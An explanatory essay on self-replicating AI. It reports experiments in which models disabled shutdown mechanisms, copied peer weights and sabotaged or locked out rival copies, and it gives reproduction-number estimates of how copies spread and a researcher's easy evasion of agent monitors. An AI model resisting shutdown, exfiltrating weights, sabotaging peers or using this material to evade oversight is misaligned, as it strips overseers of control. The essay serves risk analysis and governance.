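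Kahn reports the most extreme rates. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism of a peer it had worked well with in 99.7 per cent of trials, and Gemini 3 Pro copied a peer's weights to another server in up to 97 per cent. The behaviour was weaker towards peers that had been uncooperative, but every model Kahn lists still showed some. Gemini 3.1 Pro also often copied weights when researchers ran the scenario in harnesses that companies use.

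Instruction is a poor explanation for protecting the peer, because doing so went against the assigned task. Song told Kahn that the prompts also lacked the language stressing goals that DeepMind had blamed for earlier results. She does not know what causes the behaviour. The researchers' possible explanations include role-play, patterns from training text, an overly broad idea of harm, and a genuine motive to preserve the peer.

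Overextended harm avoidance has some support. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly refused openly, called the shutdown unethical and argued that its peer deserved an appeal. A model trained not to harm others could reach that position without any particular loyalty to AI. Comparing a peer's deletion with a human employee's dismissal would help separate harm avoidance from loyalty to AI, but Song's team had not yet tried this. Imitation is also plausible. The fictional company, OpenBrain, shares its name with the leading AI company in *AI 2027*, a widely read 2025 scenario in which AI escapes human control. A model that had met the scenario in training would have had a strong cue that it was in a similar story. Repeating the trials with a plainer company and duller documents would show how much that cue mattered.

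Models also protected themselves more often when a peer was present. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown mechanism in 1 per cent of trials when alone and in 31 per cent when it knew of a peer. Yang's *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* reports larger increases in a separate experiment, from 1 to 43 per cent for GPT-4o and from 2 to 83 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash. The low rates for models alone are consistent with DeepMind's finding that self-preservation is rare without special prompting. The higher rates show that a model that passes a shutdown test alone can still fail it when a peer is present.

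Some of this self-preservation may be for a peer's sake. Kahn reports that Gemini 3 Flash reasoned that its peer would "lose its partner" if Gemini shut down. If that was its real reason, telling it that the peer had already found a new partner should bring the rate back down. If the rate stayed high, mentioning a peer had probably changed how the model interpreted the whole situation, perhaps by making it seem more like a story about AI systems against their makers.

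### When copies get in each other's way

Copies of the same model can also fight. For Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026), researchers asked each of three copies of one model to rewrite the same program in a different programming language. The copies started with no information about one another. The researchers ran 120 four-hour episodes with each of several Claude models.

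Every model tested soon assumed that the others were obstructing it on purpose, and began to sabotage them. In many episodes one copy locked the others out of the system. Some of the sabotage used self-copying programs that nobody had asked for. These programs served the task of the agent that wrote them, but the agents did not copy themselves.

Most episodes with the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 ended by force or did not end at all, while 98 per cent of those with Claude Mythos 5 ended in a truce. The copies often apologised, cleaned up and asked a human to decide, but sometimes they reached the truce only after one copy had locked the others out. Anthropic notes that a more capable model can also act forcefully sooner, so capability alone does not make copies cooperate.

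Being identical was not enough to make copies cooperate in Anthropic's other experiments either. The agents behaved alike in two games but cooperated only in the one where they could see a shared interest. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither does. The copies all settled on the same strategy and betrayed one another at the same moment, which lowered everyone's score. In a pricing game, between three and eight agents sold the same goods, each trying to maximise its own profit. Those with a private channel had agreed on minimum prices by the third round, and even those without one matched one another's prices to the penny.

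Shared interests explain most of these results better than kinship does. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were nearly all copies of one model, and they worked together because a general way to fool the scorer would help all of them. The three programmers were also copies, but their interests conflicted because only one could succeed. The peer-preservation studies are the exception, because the models had nothing obvious to gain from protecting a peer. A history of good relations with the peer made them more protective, as it makes unrelated animals more willing to trade favours.

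No published experiment has separated these influences. A good one would independently vary whether the other agent is a copy or a different model, whether their tasks conflict, and whether they have cooperated before. The experimenters would also have to tell the agents which of them were copies, because an agent can't favour copies of itself if it can't recognise them. If copies protected one another even when their tasks conflicted and they had never cooperated, that would be evidence of something like kinship. It would also be a problem for companies that use one copy of a model to supervise another, although they already have that problem if any two models that work well together will cover for each other.

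## Estimating whether a population of copies would grow

A population of copies will grow only if new copies appear faster than people remove existing ones, whatever the system's reason for copying itself. Epidemiologists' main measure of whether an infection will spread, the reproduction number, also works for software.

### The reproduction number

The reproduction number, R, is the average number of new working copies that one copy makes before someone removes it. If a copy makes b new copies a day and lasts L days on average, then

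R = b × L

A population tends to grow if R is above 1 and to shrink if R is below 1. Only copies that can copy themselves again count towards b.

Suppose that each copy lasts 10 days on average and makes 0.3 new copies a day. Both figures are invented, since nobody has measured them outside a laboratory. Each copy then makes an average of R = 0.3 × 10 = 3 new copies over its lifetime. Because each copy also has about a one-in-ten chance of being removed each day, the population grows at a rate of 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 a day and doubles every 3.5 days (ln 2 / 0.2). After 30 days, a single initial copy would have grown to about 400 copies on average.

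An average is a poor guide to what happens to one founder, because people might remove it before it has copied itself even once. If copying and removal happen at random, removal comes first with a probability of 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.3), or one in four. Otherwise there are now two copies, and the line ends only if the descendants of both die out. The chance q that the founder's line dies out therefore satisfies

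q = 1/4 + 3/4 × q²

and the solution that applies here is q = 1/3. With ten founders on separate computers, the chance that all ten lines die out is (1/3)¹⁰, or about 1 in 59,000.

If defenders find the copies sooner, so that each lasts only 3 days, R falls to 0.9, the population halves about every three weeks, and every line eventually dies out. The break-even life is 3.3 days, so an error of half a day in estimating L could reverse the conclusion. A shrinking population can also do damage before it disappears. With R = 0.9, each founder's line totals 10 copies on average, including the founder (1 / (1 − 0.9)).

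R does not measure how fast a population grows. If each copy made three new copies a day and lasted one day, R would still be 3, but the population would double every eight hours. Growth also cannot continue forever. Once copies hold a share s of the machines they could use, the same share of their attempts lands on machines they already hold, and R falls to (1 − s) times its starting value. A population that starts with R = 3 stops growing when it holds two-thirds of the suitable machines.

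### Which inputs experiments have measured

The daily number of new copies depends on how many suitable machines a copy finds and how often it succeeds in copying itself onto one. Researchers have measured success rates on weak targets, but they know very little about how many suitable machines a copy would find.

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that each copy took 30 to 60 minutes in the Palisade experiments described earlier. The whole chain across four countries took 2 hours and 41 minutes. The researchers gave the agent its target's address, so they did not test how long finding a target would take. They think the main bottleneck is probably finding servers that are reachable, vulnerable and powerful enough.

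For L, Air and colleagues cite a 2024 report by the security company Mandiant, which put the median time for a company to detect an intrusion at 10 days. With an average lifetime of 10 days, R would exceed 1 if each copy made a new one more often than every 10 days. A copy that succeeded on one suitable machine in three would need to find such a machine more often than every 3.3 days. Copying is fast enough for growth on this assumption, so the outcome depends on how quickly copies find suitable machines and how quickly people remove the copies.

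| Input | What researchers have measured | What remains a guess |
|---|---|---|
| Time to make a copy | 30 to 60 minutes on data-centre chips | Time on household devices, apart from estimates of several days |
| Success on a suitable machine | Success rates on machines with planted or common weaknesses | Success on well-defended machines |
| Suitable machines found per day | Search within a network of 33 machines | Search across the open internet |
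| Days before removal | 10 days to detect an ordinary intrusion | How conspicuous a running copy would be |

The AI worm from the University of Toronto comes closest to a measured growth rate. It spread from one starting point to about 20 machines in seven days, a little over four doublings, or one every 1.6 days. Guan and colleagues warn that these times may be optimistic, because the infected machines shared a central pool of chips and did not have to set up the model themselves. In a separate test with real chips attached, the complete copying process worked in 22 of 32 attempts.

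Retries make the success rate of a single attempt less important. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 467*, lists the worm's success rates as about 80 per cent for finding weaknesses, 53 per cent for exploiting them and 88 per cent for copying itself, which gives about 37 per cent for a full attack. Yet the worm copied itself to 62 per cent of the network, partly because later copies tried again where earlier ones had failed. If each attempt has a 37 per cent chance of success, five independent attempts have a 90 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. A low success rate therefore protects a network only if failed attempts take the worm a long time or alert someone.

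*AgentWorm* (2026) gives a reproduction number, though for a worm that spreads between AI agents through malicious instructions and doesn't copy any weights. The paper assumes that each infected agent reaches five others per round. The measured chance of infection was 40 per cent for agents running on the model Kimi-K2.5 and 84 per cent for those on MiniMax-M2.5, so an infected agent would infect 2.0 to 4.2 others per round. Assuming also that people clean up 5 per cent of infected agents per round, each would infect 21 to 32 others before being cleaned up. By the same formulas, the worm would die out if people cleaned up more than 67 per cent of infected Kimi agents per round, or 81 per cent of MiniMax agents. The experiments measured only the chance of infection, and whether the worm would spread depends just as much on the two assumptions.

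### Thirteen thousand copies in twelve hours

Palisade also published a simulator that extends its results to a growing population. In one simulated scenario, Claude Opus produced 13,000 copies in twelve hours, according to The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves*.

The figure is easy to reproduce. Twelve hours contain 16 rounds of 45 minutes, the middle of the range that Air and colleagues measured. If every copy makes one attempt per round and 81 per cent succeed, the population grows by a factor of 1.81 each round, and 1.81¹⁶ is about 13,000. Another twelve hours would bring it to about 176 million copies, each on its own server with data-centre chips. The scenario assumes an unlimited supply of such servers, all as vulnerable as the test machines. Users of the simulator can change the number of targets, the network speed, the length of the run and the success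 rate, but Air and colleagues list no setting for removal, so the simulation shows how fast copies could appear if nobody intervened.

Palisade calls the result an upper limit, not a realistic baseline. Even as an upper limit, it is too high for the agents Palisade tested, because the Qwen model that Opus installed succeeded in only 19 per cent of its own attempts. If one Opus agent keeps making Qwen copies at its own rate while the Qwen copies reproduce at theirs, sixteen rounds produce about 65 copies instead of 13,000.

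The larger number would apply to a model as capable as Opus that could also copy its own weights. Air and colleagues tested closed models partly to estimate what open-weight models might achieve as they catch up, so the scenario is more useful as a forecast than as a description of the agents in the experiment. Its weakest assumption would still be that the supply of easy targets is unlimited.

### Doubling every few days

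Zhou and Freeman expect a replicator on household devices to be much slower, with a doubling time of days. They also expect people to have trouble stopping it, since no single machine would control the rest.

This expectation roughly fits Anthropic's estimate that a model running on television boxes would need 71 to 150 hours to set itself up on new devices. If every copy made another in that time and nobody removed any, the population would double every three to six days. At the slower speed, a copy would have to last more than about six days for the population to grow. Copies on some household devices might easily last that long, since few people check what software their television box is running.

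People do unplug television boxes, though, and Anthropic had to split its model across 15 of them. If one box goes offline, part of the model is lost unless another box holds a copy of that part. If each box has a 2 per cent chance of going offline on any day, the chance that all 15 stay on for six days is 0.98⁹⁰, or about 16 per cent. A smaller model on fewer boxes would be less likely to lose a part, but it would probably be less capable.

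Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns* describes Kimwolf, a network of more than 1.8 million Android devices controlled by ordinary malware. At 15 devices per copy, a network that size could hold 120,000 copies of a model. A population doubling every 3.5 days, as in the invented example, would grow from one copy to that number in about two months. Kimwolf shows that many devices are open to attack, but not that a small model could find them and set itself up on them without help.

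A single estimate of R cannot cover all the kinds of replicator that Anthropic's researchers describe. Besides a slow "digital slime mold" on insecure devices, they imagine a model that breaks into data centres at high speed and one that defrauds people to pay for computing. The model in data centres would make copies quickly but might also lose them quickly, because companies monitor expensive chips more closely than households monitor their televisions. The growth of the model that relies on fraud would depend on how much it could steal before banks and cloud providers closed its accounts.

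Geo.tv's *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026) collects reactions from security experts. A month before the research appeared, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had warned that AI could take over the entire internet with a persistent network of hijacked machines within a year or sooner. Ciaran Martin, former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, replied that running a small model on cheap televisions was not a security crisis. He found the research interesting but detected "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration". Zhengxiong Li of the University of Colorado Denver was more worried, because he thought a worm that could improvise its attacks and had no central service behind it might be difficult to contain.

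Martin's objection holds for what Anthropic demonstrated, because the model that directed the copying could not run on the devices. Li is worried about what would happen once a model capable enough to direct the copying could also run on them. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University took a position between the two, saying that the likelihood of AI spreading on its own is unknown and "not zero". That seems fair, because two of the four inputs in the table have hardly been measured for AI.

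### What would slow the copies down

Sceptics most often cite the size of a model's weights as a limit on its spread. According to Futurism, Jamieson O'Reilly, the security expert who criticised Palisade's test machines, told The Guardian that sending 100 gigabytes through a company's network for every new machine would be extremely noticeable. The larger Qwen model in Palisade's tests takes up about 119 gigabytes. Copying it would take at least 16 minutes at one gigabit per second and more than two and a half hours at 100 megabits per second.

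Air and colleagues agree that defenders could in principle detect such transfers, new model servers and unusual chip use. But they point out that companies working with AI routinely move large models, and that the agents in the study used several transfer methods, so no single pattern would reveal every transfer. Some agents downloaded the weights from a public website instead of copying them from the first machine. O'Reilly's point is strongest for an ordinary office network, where a 100-gigabyte transfer would be unusual. Such a network is also less likely to have the chips that a large model needs.

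An agent may be able to copy itself without moving any model weights. The essay *personality self replicators* notes that a few small text files, about 50 kilobytes in all, define what is distinctive about an agent built with software such as OpenClaw. These files are more than two million times smaller than the larger Qwen model, and sending them would attract no attention. Each copy would still need a model to run on, and if it used a company's model, the company could cut it off. Access to a model would then limit copying, instead of the difficulty of moving weights.

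Suitable hardware is scarce for large models. Air and colleagues say that only a small fraction of internet-connected servers have chips that could run the models they tested, though they expect the fraction to rise as models shrink and companies buy more chips. Small models can run on many more types of hardware. In Anthropic's tests, a model with nine billion parameters got a model running on eight of nine types. However, models run more slowly on cheaper devices and can make fewer copies in a day.

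An agent that rents its computers has to pay for them. Air and colleagues estimate that a chip able to run the smaller Qwen models costs $1 to $2 an hour, or $24 to $48 a day. The $50 that the OpenLife agent sami had earned by day 75 would have paid for one or two days. For a population to grow this way, each copy must earn its own rent and save enough to start another. Rents could also rise. Clark reports the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's argument that a chip able to do a software engineer's work would rent for more than $250,000 a year, about 15 times the current price, because people would pay for what it could earn. A capable rogue agent could earn more in that market, but it would have to bid against legitimate businesses for chips. Stealing computing power avoids the rent but gives the owner a reason to look for the thief.

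AISI's tests cover part of this route. AISI uses simulated payment processors and cloud providers where it can, so a success shows that a model can work through the steps of renting a computer, but not how long a real provider would take to notice and close the account. For an agent that rents, L depends on that delay.

Patching, or fixing weaknesses in software, reduces the number of machines a copy can use. It also helps prevent reinfection, since a machine that people clean but do not patch can catch the same worm again. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) lists other measures that still work against an adaptive AI worm, including isolating infected machines, cancelling stolen passwords and dividing up a network. Guan and colleagues' worm could use newly published weaknesses, so defenders would have to patch quickly. The Decoder notes that AI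 agents could help them do so, and Clark imagines defensive agents that patrol the internet like white blood cells. It is still unclear whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI, and any estimate of R several years ahead has to assume an answer.

Rival software could also remove copies or occupy the machines they need. SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware* describes the experiment, covered earlier, in which copies of one Claude model attacked each other while working on the same program. Anthropic reportedly designed the experiment to mirror behaviour it had already seen in real use. Agents will evidently fight over a shared machine, but a test of three agents with conflicting tasks is not enough to estimate how often one worm would drive out another. Competition might also favour copies that defend themselves better, as the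 section on evolution suggests.

Models sometimes refuse to attack, which can slow the population's growth. The Qwen model with 122 billion parameters refused in 77 of 124 first-stage runs, and GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of 82. The published success rates exclude these runs. Including them lowers the Qwen model's rate from 19 per cent to 7 per cent. A copy that refuses makes no further copies, so refusals on this scale would lower R a good deal. But the refusals were inconsistent, and anyone who wants to launch a worm can retrain an open-weight model until it stops refusing.

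### Where the first copy comes from

The reproduction number describes what happens after a first copy is running, but it doesn't measure how often a first copy would start running. The expected number of lasting populations is the number of founders multiplied by the chance that each founder's line survives. In the invented example, that chance is two in three.

People could supply those founders deliberately. Air and colleagues expect both criminals and groups working for governments to have reasons to release AI worms, and the models and harnesses that completed their tests are free to download. Someone who releases a worm can also try again if the first line dies out. This is one reason the experts who spoke to Live Science worried more about criminals using AI agents than about AI escaping by itself.

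In its 2024 rogue replication threat model, as Air and colleagues summarise it, METR treated autonomous agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct class of threat. Acquiring resources lets an agent make more copies, and evading shutdown keeps those copies running longer. Neither is enough alone, because an agent that cannot hide may lose copies as fast as it makes them, and one without resources cannot make any.

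In 2026, after METR wrote, Air and colleagues showed an AI agent breaking into a computer and installing its own weights there, which they believe no one had shown before. Their experiment makes part of the threat more credible, but a rogue agent would face obstacles that a criminal's worm would not. If it ran on a closed model, it would first have to steal or recreate the model's weights, then find enough hardware to run them. It might avoid this by installing a smaller open-weight model, as Opus did, but its descendants would be less capable.

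There is little evidence so far that models try to escape without some prompting. Air and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which Greenblatt and others trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model then copied out its weights in 35 to 80 per cent of trials, compared with 0.5 per cent in a control condition. Air and colleagues add that AISI reported no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its tests up to 2025, although the models had become much more capable of it.

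Jeffrey Ladish, Palisade's director, told The Guardian that people are rapidly approaching the point where nobody could shut down a rogue AI, because it could copy itself to thousands of computers. He may be right about the capability, but for his warning to come true, a model would also have to try to copy itself, and the copies would have to survive people's efforts to find them.

### The Morris worm

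A program can do a lot of harm by multiplying, even if it has no goals of its own and its author intends no damage. On the evening of 2 November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm from a computer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. A friend said Morris had only wanted to see whether it could be done. The worm spread between computers running versions of the Unix operating system by exploiting flaws in their software and guessing weak passwords.

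Morris had planned for the worm to check whether a computer already had a copy, and skip it if so. But he realised that administrators could protect an uninfected computer by making it give a false "yes". He therefore had the worm copy itself anyway 14 per cent of the time when the answer was "yes".

This rule caused most of the damage. Suppose other copies try to infect a computer that already has the worm 50 times a day. With the check alone, the computer would still be running one copy at the end of the day, but with Morris's rule it would gain about seven more. Each extra copy used processing time and tried to infect other computers, until many machines were too slow to use. The computer scientist Michael Rabin, whose ideas about randomness had inspired the rule, later said Morris should have tried it on a simulator first.

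Clifford Stoll, a systems administrator who studied the outbreak, found that the worm had infected 2,000 computers within fifteen hours. Starting from one machine, it would have doubled about every 80 minutes. The usual total of 6,000 comes from a guess that the worm had reached a tenth of the roughly 60,000 computers then on the internet. Stoll thought the true number was only a couple of thousand.

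Removing the worm from a computer often took two days, and a clean machine could be reinfected by its neighbours. Administrators could not remove copies fast enough to stop the growth, so they tried to reduce the number of new ones. Regional networks disconnected from the main network and from each other for several days, which kept the worm from spreading between them while people cleaned the machines. Fixes for the flaws then stopped the worm from using them to spread.

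The worm could run on only two families of computer, and Stoll observed that it would have disabled far more machines if they had all used the same software. A worm that can work out how to attack and run on unfamiliar machines would be less limited by such differences. Disconnecting networks from each other would still slow it, but far more people and services now depend on those connections than in 1988. After the outbreak, the American defence research agency DARPA funded a centre at Carnegie Mellon University to coordinate responses to future emergencies.

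## Setting a threshold and choosing a response

Each test gives a separate result, and someone still has to turn these into a decision. The table applies the tests to five systems. "Laboratory AI replicator" means the open-weight Qwen agent that Palisade's researchers let spread across four countries, and "company-run model" means any commercial model on its maker's servers.

| System | Self-maintenance | Copying | Evolution | Orientation: is the goal its own? | Growth |
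|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris worm | No: the computers' owners kept it running | Yes | No: exact copies | No: its author's | Yes: doubled about every 80 minutes |
| Laboratory AI replicator | Partly: it broke into new computers but could not repair them | Yes: three stages | No: exact copies of the weights | No: the researchers' | Unknown outside test conditions |
| Hintze's tiny models | No: the researcher's software ran and trained them | Yes, inside that software | Yes | No: they pursued no goal | No: the software held the population at 100 |
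| Company-run AI model | No: staff and suppliers do the work | No: the company starts each copy | Partly: people choose which versions to build on | Unclear: it serves users, but some models have resisted shutdown in tests | No: numbers rise only when the company adds copies |
| Mirror bacterium (not yet made) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unknown, but it might spread through many ecosystems |

A regulator could not reliably identify dangerous systems by adding up the answers and setting a pass mark. With one point for "yes", half a point for "partly" and nothing for the rest, the mirror bacterium scores 4, the Morris worm and Hintze's models score 2 each, the laboratory replicator 1.5 and the company-run model 0.5. The Morris worm clogged a couple of thousand computers, yet it ties with models that never left a researcher's software. The bacteria in yoghurt would score 5, more than the mirror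 bacterium, because they are known to grow.

Adding up the results of the five tests is misleading because the properties matter in combination. Inherited differences, for example, make machines harder to remove only when there is a population of them. The total also leaves out how much harm one copy can do, because none of the tests measures it.

A profile keeps the answers separate and adds two estimates: how much harm one copy could do, and how long people would need to stop it. It can then support rules for particular combinations:

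- If copies can copy themselves again and might appear faster than people remove them, contain the system, whatever its goals.
- If those copies also vary and pass on their differences, repeat the safety tests on later generations.
- If the system obtains its own money or computers, don't rely on its owner to stop it by ceasing to pay.
- If one copy could do severe harm, restrict it even if it fails every biological test.

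### Autonomous replication as a danger threshold

The best-known threshold for self-copying AI combines self-maintenance and copying with the ability to change plans. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, set it out for METR, which had until recently been called ARC Evals. By their definition, an AI system is capable of autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA) to the extent that it can do all of these things by itself:

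1. Make money, for example through freelance work or cybercrime.
2. Use money or other resources to get more computing power.
3. Install its weights and harness on new systems, and improve itself.
4. Recognise when a strategy is failing and try another.

A system can meet the threshold without being able to steal its own weights or escape from its developer. Kinniment and colleagues deliberately left this requirement out so that the threshold would remain useful if someone leaked or stole the weights, since the model could then have its weights without needing to escape.

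They chose ARA as a threshold because it changes what an assessor has to consider. A developer can limit what a model does by limiting its access and running time. Once copies are running elsewhere, the assessor has to consider what thousands or millions of them could do over several years. The copies might spend their earnings on more copies, train themselves further, or get better at designing biological weapons. Even crude crimes such as blackmail could do serious harm on that scale.

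Kinniment and colleagues tested four agents, three built on GPT-4 and one on Claude, on 12 tasks. The easiest was to find a password in a set of files. One of the hardest was to use a fake email to get the university login of a student who had consented to the test. On that task, one agent took more than a hundred actions but researched a different person with the same name. The agents completed only the easiest tasks, and Kinniment and colleagues judged them far from capable of autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA). The tests measured ability rather than willingness, so when a model refused a step, a tester replaced the refusal with a sentence agreeing to continue.

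The 12 tasks that Kinniment and colleagues used in 2023 were all meant to be easier than autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA). Like AISI's RepliBench, they were therefore better for ruling out ARA than for confirming it. As models began to succeed at such tasks, testers lost their best reason for ruling it out. Kinniment and colleagues had already warned that their tests gave little assurance about the next generation of models, or about existing models with more training or a better harness.

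### Why companies demoted it

Anthropic included ARA in the first version of its safety policy, in September 2023, as a trigger for stronger safeguards. Pan and colleagues note that the company's interpretation of ARA put more weight on attacking. The company considered whether a model could make real progress in gathering resources, exploiting software flaws, deceiving people and surviving without help.

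In October 2024 Anthropic turned the trigger into a "checkpoint". If a model reached it, Anthropic would run more tests and speed up its work on safeguards, but the safeguards would no longer become compulsory. The changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that the company had partly wanted a threshold in place while it learned more about the threats. It later concluded that the ability levels it had first considered did not require the stronger safeguards.

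The July 2026 version sets thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, for AI that could commit sabotage in high-stakes settings, and for AI that automates research. Replication is no longer a trigger in its own right. The sabotage threshold applies to AI that people rely on heavily and that has extensive access to sensitive assets. It would cover some self-copying systems, but not a copy hidden on a rented server, because people don't rely heavily on that copy and it doesn't have that access.

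OpenAI made a similar change in April 2025, in the second version of its framework, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The framework has Tracked Categories, for which OpenAI tests its major models and can hold back a release, and Research Categories, which it studies in case they become more serious. OpenAI tracks a risk only if it meets five criteria:

- Someone can describe a plausible route from the ability to severe harm.
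- Tests can measure the ability.
- The harm would be severe.
- People could not already cause it without advanced AI.
- The harm would be immediate, or people would have no practical way to remedy it.

OpenAI split up its Model Autonomy category, which had included ARA. It kept AI self-improvement as a Tracked Category and made ARA a Research Category, on the grounds that nobody had yet worked out in enough detail how ARA would lead to severe harm. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* adds that the company is developing such accounts, along with better tests, for all its Research Categories.

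OpenAI's definition of ARA is demanding. The model must be able to survive, copy itself, resist shutdown, acquire resources and commit crimes that together cause severe harm, and it must do so without using abilities that a Tracked Category already covers. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Palisade's agent broke into its target computers, so a more capable version would count mainly as a cybersecurity risk, which OpenAI does track. ARA's demotion matters most for a replicator that rents its servers, whether it earns the money or gets it by fraud.

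In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported preliminary evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the framework's highest level for cybersecurity. OpenAI said that this evidence and the Hugging Face break-in had made its containment work more urgent.

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz criticised the demotion in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. He agreed that replication and self-improvement are distinct threats but thought replication was mature enough to track, and pointed to RepliBench, which had come out the same week. Later experiments partly support this objection, because they have made replication easier to measure and shown a plausible route from one computer to the next. But they haven't shown that a population would grow outside a laboratory or cause harm on the scale that OpenAI's definition requires.

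AI companies now pay more attention to AI that automates AI research. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) lists Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic among the developers whose safety policies cover this risk. This risk is also hard to measure. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) wrote in its policy's change log that confidently ruling out that a model had reached its threshold for automated research was becoming harder and required more subjective judgements than it would like.

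### Red lines and laws

Some scientists want replication to be an absolute limit. In March 2024, Chinese and Western researchers including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao signed a statement in Beijing that proposed several "red lines" for AI. One was that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. In September 2025 the Global Call for AI Red Lines, whose supporters included Nobel laureates and former heads of state, asked governments to agree on limits of this kind by the end of 2026. It gave self-replication as one example.

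People disagree about whether AI has already crossed this line. The title of the first Fudan study says it has, but the researchers had told the models to copy themselves and had supplied the computers, which looks a lot like human approval and help. If the line forbids the ability to copy, it covers every model that could copy itself on command, including open-weight models that thousands of people have already downloaded. If it forbids only unapproved copying, the Fudan experiments did not cross it. A treaty would have to choose between restricting what developers may build, as the first reading does, and restricting what a system may do.

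Existing laws mostly treat replication as part of the broader problem of losing control of AI. The preamble to the European Union's AI Act mentions models that copy themselves as one possible source of large-scale risk. The Act's code of practice calls for developers of the most powerful models to assess the risk of losing control of them. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model evades their control.

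OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company meets both sets of rules. It covers much smaller harms than the Preparedness Framework does, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident. It divides loss of control into three tiers, most of which OpenAI calls exploratory. The top tier is for models that outperform the best human experts on most complex projects, and one example it gives is the ability to gain resources "against active countermeasures". A less capable model that multiplied quickly might never reach that tier. The Toronto worm, for instance, ran on a model that fits on a single chip.

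GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* points out that company safety policies were a foundation for California's law, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. Company decisions about what to track can therefore influence what the law covers. If every company treats replication as a minor category, a law that requires companies to follow their own policies will do little about it.

Caixin Global's *China Issues Guidelines to Standardize AI Agent Development* (2026) reports that three Chinese regulators issued joint guidelines for AI agents in May, partly to help the country reach 70 per cent adoption of agents and smart devices by 2027. According to PolicyCN's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*, the guidelines distinguish decisions that only the user may make, those that need the user's authorisation, and those an agent may make alone. An agent must not go beyond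 what its user has authorised.

Chinese standard-setters followed with two drafts in July. The first sets safety requirements for how agents interact with one another and with outside tools. MLex's *China advances AI-agent governance with draft security guide, mandatory standard* (2026) reports that officials have also approved work on a compulsory national standard. The second draft sets out how to grade the security of AI applications, as China Briefing's *China's Draft Standard on AI Application Security Classification* explains.

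The authorisation rule in the May guidelines could cover self-copying without mentioning it, since an agent that moved to an unapproved server would be breaking the rule. It would not prevent copying that a user had authorised. Grading by application can miss the ability to self-copy, because an agent that answers customers' questions for a shop looks harmless, but the model behind it may be able to copy itself.

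### At large or inside the company

People who want a threshold for replication mainly fear that a system could no longer be switched off once copies of it were at large. *AI 2027*, the scenario mentioned earlier, has inspired exercises in which officials and researchers act out a crisis. *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity* describes one of these exercises, held in Washington, in which an AI system openly turned against people. The players took a few months to shut it down internationally by unplugging the servers, and by then a very capable system was hiding on a few other computers. Most of the players thought it would probably outmanoeuvre everyone and expand again, so they concluded that they had lost.

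The exercise is weak evidence about real systems because the players decided the outcome by imagining what a superintelligence could do. It is more useful as a warning about delay, since unplugging every known server fails if a copy is already running on an unknown one.

Others worry more about AI that never leaves its developer. An escaped copy has to find computers, pay for them or steal them, and stay hidden. At the chip rental prices given earlier, a thousand copies using one chip each would cost $24,000 to $48,000 a day. The best models would be even harder to run in secret. A server with eight 80-gigabyte chips has 640 gigabytes of fast memory, too little for an uncompressed one-terabyte model. An agent inside an AI company may already have access to large numbers of chips and may be helping to write the code for its successors. Anthropic's policy identifies such agents as the most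 likely source of catastrophic sabotage in the near term, because they could influence how later models are trained and distort the evidence about whether those models are safe.

METR's first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026 and summarised in its *Progress Report* (2026), examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR uses the term "rogue deployment" for a set of agents that run autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a very small one. But they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept it running if the company had made shutting it down a high priority. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months.

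The motive METR had in mind was to finish a task, or appear to have finished it, rather than to survive. Agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their authority for this purpose. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken extreme steps to gain long-term power. The agents were much better at software projects with easily checked results than at stealth or anticipating an opponent, which helps explain why METR thought a company could still defeat them.

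A METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors its agents. Acting in place of an AI model, the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. However, the monitors would have caught the plan almost at once if they could have read the researcher's notes. The best models at the time had to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems, so METR thought they would struggle greatly to get past the monitors unnoticed. This protection would weaken if later models could plan an attack without writing anything down.

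METR's findings support only part of the second view, because METR did not compare these agents with AI that has escaped. The findings show that a rogue deployment could realistically begin inside an AI company. They also show what people would lose if copies got out, since a company can search and switch off its own computers, but nobody can do that for every computer in the world.

Which situation is worse depends largely on how capable the system is. A weak model that spread across television boxes might waste electricity for years without doing much else, and a weak model inside a company would probably get caught before it did lasting damage. A very capable model would be dangerous in either place. One inside a company might also use its position to escape, since the weights are stored there. People on both sides of the dispute therefore have reason to start by watching the agents inside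 AI companies.

### Matching the response to the result

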